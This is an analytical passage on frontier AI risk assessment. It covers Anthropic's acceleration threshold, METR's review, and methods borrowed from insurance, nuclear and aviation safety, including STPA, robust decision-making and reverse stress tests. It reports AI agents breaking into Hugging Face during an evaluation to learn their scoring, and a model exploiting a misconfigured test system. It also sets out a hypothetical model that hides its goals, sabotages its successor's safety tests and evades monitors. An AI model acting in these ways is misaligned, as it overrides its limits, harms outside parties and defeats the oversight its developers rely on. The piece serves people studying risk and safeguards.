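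That reason has merit, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself increase the danger. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, more than METR itself considers ideal. METR accepts no payment from the companies it works with, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of the misalignment section. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted nothing and did not change their conclusions.

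Anthropic's incentives may explain the mild estimates, but so may the habit of extending the slower trend of earlier years, which people with no product to sell also did. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

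### Meeting a threshold by expectation

In the weeks around METR's reports, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings to investors changed quickly. Zinner compares three versions of them.

| Date of filing | Position on the acceleration threshold |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
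| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic said it based its final decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

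Ajeya Cotra read METR's public report and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

Acting on forecasts is better than waiting for proof. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done, just as flood records show that a river has changed only after several floods. TEPCO responded to its highest tsunami estimates by commissioning more research, whereas Anthropic acted on a forecast before the evidence was complete. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

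The practical consequences were also unclear in November, when Anthropic said it was still evaluating them. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' behaviour, and closer monitoring of all work on the models, whether by people or by the models themselves. It also requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. If no current model has crossed it, the review requirement may not yet apply, even though the company has declared the threshold met.

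### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and apparently broke in to find out how OpenAI would score it. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to an investigation by Redwood Research and METR summarised in *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

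OpenAI had considered several parts of such an event. Its 2025 framework had a category for cyberattacks and listed long-running autonomous work and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for further study. Its *o1 System Card* (2024) had also described a small precedent. During a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start, the model found a badly configured part of the testing system and used it to obtain the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless but noted that the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal in an unexpected way.

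The 2024 case had no outside victim and no group of agents working together. The 2025 framework also had no threat model in which agents attacked another company while OpenAI was testing them. Its cyber category mainly concerned how much damage a model could do in the world. For models at its second-highest level, "High", the framework mostly required safeguards before release, but it required them throughout development only at the highest level, "Critical". The break-in therefore happened before the stage at which much of this protection was meant to apply.

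The break-in was also far too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The plan did not cover it because it was a different kind of event, just as British influenza planners had not prepared for a coronavirus. OpenAI had the elements of the scenario but had apparently not combined them.

The company's reaction fits that reading. It called the episode a "warning shot". X-Risk Daily's newsletter, *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), reported that in August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The newsletter also wrote that the break-in had caught officials "unawares". Earlier in August, OpenAI had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after internal tests found significant progress in cybersecurity, which X-Risk Daily reported as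 crossing the "critical" threshold. The threshold could prompt action on a danger that the framework had named in advance.

The investigators also had trouble establishing what had happened. They used AI agents to help review about 1,300 very long transcripts, but the agents repeatedly left out evidence and overstated their confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, so even an outside investigation of a past event depended on the developer's records.

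## How AI risk assessments could test worse cases

Banks and nuclear regulators have methods that might help AI developers anticipate events like the Hugging Face break-in. Not all of those methods will work for AI, which differs from a bank or a dam in several ways.

AI has almost no record of catastrophic losses. If powerful models had been in wide use for three years without a catastrophe, that would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of catastrophe as high as 63%. Data on smaller incidents help a little, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports. The recorded events may be the ones that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or the worst.

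The hazard also grows between assessments. If a danger doubles every four months, it is 2.8 times as large after six months. In a 2024 exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and the AI models of the time made little difference to their plans. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask in *Dark Speculation* whether the same teams would do better later, which the 2024 exercise could not test.

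Finally, opponents adapt. Unlike floodwater, a criminal looks for weak points in a defence, and an AI model might too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages and learn from their failures. If every attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 10% of the time. If the chance starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, that figure is over 99%.

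### Which older methods still work

| Method | Usefulness for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Replay or enlarge the worst past event | Poor, because there is no catastrophe to replay |
| Estimate return periods from past data | Poor, because it needs many events and stable conditions |
| Test against a fixed list of accidents | Partial, because the list will be incomplete |
| Start from failure and work backwards | Good, because it needs no loss history |
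| Assume a safeguard has failed, whatever the cause | Good, for the same reason |
| Reopen the assessment when evidence changes | Good, if reviewers can keep up |

Touzet and colleagues explain why a fixed list works better for a reactor than for an AI model. Engineers can use physical laws to calculate whether a reactor will overheat after a pipe breaks. AI developers train a model on data and cannot work out its behaviour from a blueprint. People use the same model for many purposes, it may have abilities nobody expected, and it can find ways around safety rules. Developers also cannot safely test some dangers directly, such as losing control of a model.

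After Fukushima, European nuclear regulators avoided part of this problem by telling operators to assume that a plant had lost power, whatever the reason. AI developers could similarly assume that a model's safety training had failed, or that someone had stolen the model, and work out what would still limit the harm.

### Catastrophe stories with separate underwriters

Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues propose a way to find dangers missing from the list, borrowed from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme sends insurers a detailed story of an attack that has never happened, and they have to estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims. In one story, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, under specified wind conditions.

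Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a repeated process for AI:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Separate underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for harmful events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
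5. It publishes the story and the figures for decision-makers to use.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

A useful story includes a turning point at which a different action would have prevented the loss. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI model for help and then gains access to a laboratory. The developer could intervene by watching for such requests, and the security services could intervene by watching laboratory supplies.

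The mathematical model behind the proposal divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each type of catastrophe strikes at random, at an average rate of *λ* times a year, and causes an average loss of *ξ*. The expected yearly loss is

*λ* × *ξ*

A catastrophe that comes once in 200 years and costs $400 billion therefore adds $2 billion a year. An analyst who never speculates systematically might still think of this danger, with a probability of *π*. On average, the analyst's estimate will be too low by

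(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*

If *π* is 25%, the shortfall is $1.5 billion a year. The analyst will also underestimate how much losses vary from year to year. Speculation helps most in the early rounds if casual observers gradually get better at spotting dangers themselves.

This result is weaker than it looks because Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true figure. They allow for random errors in the underwriters' loss figures, but in the main model these errors average out to zero. The mathematics shows that leaving out a danger makes the total smaller, but it doesn't show that the underwriters' total is right.

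Separating writers from underwriters is meant to keep a frightening story from being mistaken for a likely one. The writers can make a story as terrible as they like, and the underwriters can still call it extremely improbable. Separation should also make overly mild scenarios less common, because writers who do not have to defend a risk rating have less reason to soften the story. In a developer's own risk report, by contrast, the same company describes the danger and rates it.

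The underwriters may be too anxious. Suppose four estimates put the expected loss from one danger at $2 billion a year and a fifth, inflated by anxiety, puts it at $200 billion. The average jumps to about $42 billion, which might be enough to trigger a ban. With 49 estimates of $2 billion instead of four, the average would be about $6 billion. But averaging would dilute an accurate warning just as much. Averaging all of TEPCO's tsunami estimates would have given a height well below that of the actual wave.

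Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Writers may keep producing variations on familiar stories, and criminals could learn from published ones. A misaligned AI model might avoid harmful actions people have prepared for and choose one they have not imagined. Keeping some stories secret would reduce that danger but make it harder for experts to share what they know.

The process had not been tried on AI when it was proposed. The insurance programme shows that underwriters can put a price on an invented catastrophe, but since the attacks never happened, nobody knows how accurate the prices were.

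### Fixed tests and probabilities in five industries

In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues, mostly from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, compared how five industries model risk. All five combined fixed pass-or-fail tests with estimates of probability.

| Industry | Example of a fixed test | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor must survive a major break in a coolant pipe | Model thousands of possible accidents |
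| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Rank hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Score how severe a software flaw is | Simulate yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Test a bank against a set recession | Estimate the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed |
| Submarines | Prove with verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight | Study new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

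Fixed tests and probability estimates compensate for each other's weaknesses. A fixed test requires protection against a severe event even if someone argues that it is unlikely. Estimating probabilities forces analysts to examine many more ways things could go wrong. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors, which had been hard to predict with fixed tests. Probabilistic methods, which American regulators had first applied on a large scale in 1975, were better suited to such chains.

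Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI. Developers would build detailed scenarios and estimate the likelihood and harm of each step, allowing for steps that depend on one another. Independent experts could then audit the work, and regulators could compare the estimates with limits set in advance. For the most severe harms, Touzet and colleagues want proof that the harm cannot happen. No current method can give that proof for a frontier model, so they call for urgent research into AI systems whose safety developers can verify mathematically.

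The survey is good evidence that mature industries use more than one kind of test, but weaker evidence that the combination makes them safe, because banks used both kinds before 2008 and still failed. The demand for proof also leaves open what regulators should do when a developer cannot prove that a model is safe. They still have to decide whether to stop the model or accept some risk, and Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers.

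They also criticise reliance on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. People who set out to prove that a system is safe may look for evidence that supports that conclusion. They cite Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, who suggests that safety cases would be better if the people writing them tried to show that the system was unsafe.

### Finding unsafe commands

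Leveson also helped develop System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and what conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands in the system and what feedback they receive. Finally, they ask how each command could become unsafe and what could cause that.

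Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies the method to a hypothetical AI company whose agent helps with research. Staff can shut the agent down, and the method prompts analysts to consider four ways for this command to go wrong:

- Staff do not shut the agent down when they should.
- They shut it down when nothing is wrong.
- They do it too late.
- They keep it off for too long.

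Analysts ask these simple questions about every command, including those that pass between pieces of software. This could help with problems like the Hugging Face break-in, because an STPA diagram of the evaluation would have included the agents, their routes to one another and their connection to the outside world. Analysts might still have missed the attack if they had left a route off the diagram.

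Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggests that AI could do more of the analysis because the steps are systematic. The study was done on paper and did not test a working AI system. The practical evidence comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. According to Google, doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is a good result for little effort, but service failures are much more common and easier to recognise than AI catastrophes.

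### Comparing plans across many futures

Robust decision-making is a way to choose a plan when experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Analysts test each plan in many plausible futures, judge it by several measures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Planners often use it for climate change and natural disasters.

The invented example below compares three plans for a new AI model. The figures are benefits minus harm, in arbitrary units.

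| Future | Release to everyone | Release to vetted users | Do not release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Safeguards fail, with limited harm | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| Safeguards fail, with severe harm | −1,000 | −50 | 0 |

One common measure is regret, the gap between a plan's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. The largest possible regret is 1,000 for a full release, 100 for no release and 50 for a release to vetted users. A cautious developer would therefore release to vetted users.

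The developer can also work out how likely severe harm would have to be to change the decision. If only the first and last futures are possible, releasing the model to everyone has the better average result as long as the chance of severe harm is below about 4%. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 10% or 40% can still agree on the decision, because both estimates are above 4%.

A real analysis would need many more futures, including some in which a competitor releases a similar model anyway. Ziosi and colleagues say the suitability of such methods for frontier AI remains largely untested. The method also still depends on imagining a bad enough case. Without the table's last row, a full release would have the smallest maximum regret.

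### Whether a list of scenarios can limit the risk

Some critics think better scenarios cannot solve the central problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, argues that companies grow AI systems by training them and do not understand what they have made. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a conflict with a superhuman AI to a game against a much stronger chess program, in which a human can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. On this view, a developer could block every attack on its list and still be defeated by one nobody had thought of.

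The argument is strong against any claim that a list sets an upper limit on risk. Carpenter and colleagues' own model leaves every unimagined catastrophe out of the estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts similarly thought that many current methods may in effect give only a lower limit, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of the danger.

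A developer can still use a lower limit on risk to decide which safeguard to build first, or to conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, but not to conclude that a model is safe. An incomplete list also does not prove that the remaining risk is large. MIRI bases that claim on other arguments, mainly that a superhuman AI would probably have goals its makers did not intend and would be able to pursue them. It wants an international halt to the development of such systems rather than a better list.

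The opposite worry is that a worst case with unlimited losses makes every decision look the same. If assessors treat human extinction as an infinite loss, a 1-in-10 chance and a 1-in-10-billion chance both give an infinite expected loss. Releasing a model, restricting it and leaving the field to a less careful competitor might each carry some chance of extinction, so the calculation could not rank them. Carpenter and colleagues warn against a version of this mistake, letting one imagined event with an enormous loss outweigh every possible benefit of AI. They add that an end-of-the-world scenario should include humanity's best likely response.

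Assessors who can't put a value on a catastrophe can still compare its probability under each plan. For example, a plan with a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction is better than one with a 1-in-100 chance. This does not answer MIRI, which considers catastrophe the likely result of building superhuman AI with current methods.

### A reverse test of a "low" rating

A reverse stress test, which starts by assuming a failure, could make a reassuring conclusion easier to check. The illustration below begins with Anthropic's August 2026 rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", but its assumptions are simplified and its numbers are invented.

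The assessors start by supposing that an AI model working inside a company secretly weakened the safety tests for its successor, which went on to cause a disaster. They then work backwards. Tests must have failed to reveal the first model's harmful goals and underestimated its abilities. Monitoring must have missed the sabotage, and staff must have been unable to stop the model or repair the damage in time.

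Suppose each of these four protections has a 1-in-10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If the company learns that one has already failed, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. The original rating therefore depends on all four assumptions, although a disaster is not inevitable if one proves false.

The assessors would next decide what evidence would show each assumption failing before the next risk report, and set the limits in advance.

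| Assumption | Evidence that it has failed | Limit for reopening the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tests would reveal harmful goals | The model deceives people in real work but not in similar tests | One confirmed case |
| Tests measured the model's full abilities | Outside testers with better tools get higher scores | A score 10% higher |
| Monitoring would catch sabotage | Monitors miss harmless sabotage that testers have planted | One miss in 300 trials |
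| Staff could stop the model in time | An unannounced shutdown drill takes too long | More than 30 minutes |
| Models in use are no more capable than the one assessed | A newer model scores higher on the same tests | Any new model above the old score |

If monitors catch all 30 planted cases of sabotage, they could still be missing up to about 10% of similar cases, at the 95% confidence level. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to lower that limit to 1%. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought to plant.

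The assessors should also look for a single cause that could defeat several protections, such as a model's ability to recognise tests and monitoring. If there is a 1-in-50 chance that this ability defeats the first three protections, and staff fail to stop the model one time in ten, the chance of disaster is at least 1 in 500, which is 20 times the original estimate.

The assumption about harmful goals is the hardest to check, because a model that hid its goals well might leave no evidence of them. Assessors could instead assume that the model has harmful goals, which raises the original figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The rating might still be "low", but readers would know that it didn't depend on the model's good intentions.

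This kind of test could work well for a simpler safeguard. Weekly checks with harmless test messages might have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening programs much sooner, if they had covered every route by which people used the models.

### What is still missing

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to learn what stops AI risk models from becoming more reliable. The most serious obstacle is the lack of outcomes to compare with the forecasts. Flood insurers can check their models against flood records, but checking AI risk models the same way would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

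Developers can at least check individual steps. In some experiments, novice hackers attempt a task with and without an AI model, and the difference shows how much the model helps. Assessors could compare such results with the figure in their risk model before using the results to update that figure. The comparison would not confirm the estimate for a whole attack, since real attackers choose their targets and change their methods.

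Most current risk models also treat their steps as independent. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so assuming independence makes a successful attack look too unlikely. A scenario with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45, so a more detailed scenario can give a less accurate answer if the assessors cannot estimate how its steps are related.

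Researchers have made the most progress with cyberattacks. A SaferAI project built nine risk models that break attacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI increased the risk across the types of attack studied, though for different reasons. The project used estimates from human experts and from AI models playing experts. Asking AI models to judge the risks of AI carries an obvious danger, and nobody has yet shown that the final estimates are accurate.

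Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers in older industries know from long experience how often their safeguards fail, while some AI safeguards are too new to have a track record. A developer that assumes its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests may be relying on test results that will no longer hold once real attackers learn to get around the filters, which they will soon do.

Workshop participants suggested using several risk models with different assumptions. If the same safeguard ranks as the most useful in every model, a developer can reasonably build it first, even if their estimates of the size of the risk differ. A shared ranking is less reassuring if every model omits the same danger.

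They also wanted developers to record the evidence for each assumption and reopen an assessment when that evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack. Somebody outside the company needs enough access to check this. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests limited to a model's outputs can miss dangers, but deeper access creates security risks. Developers may hesitate to disclose a danger before they have fixed it, because they could face lawsuits. Some participants therefore proposed legal protection for companies that report such dangers in good faith.
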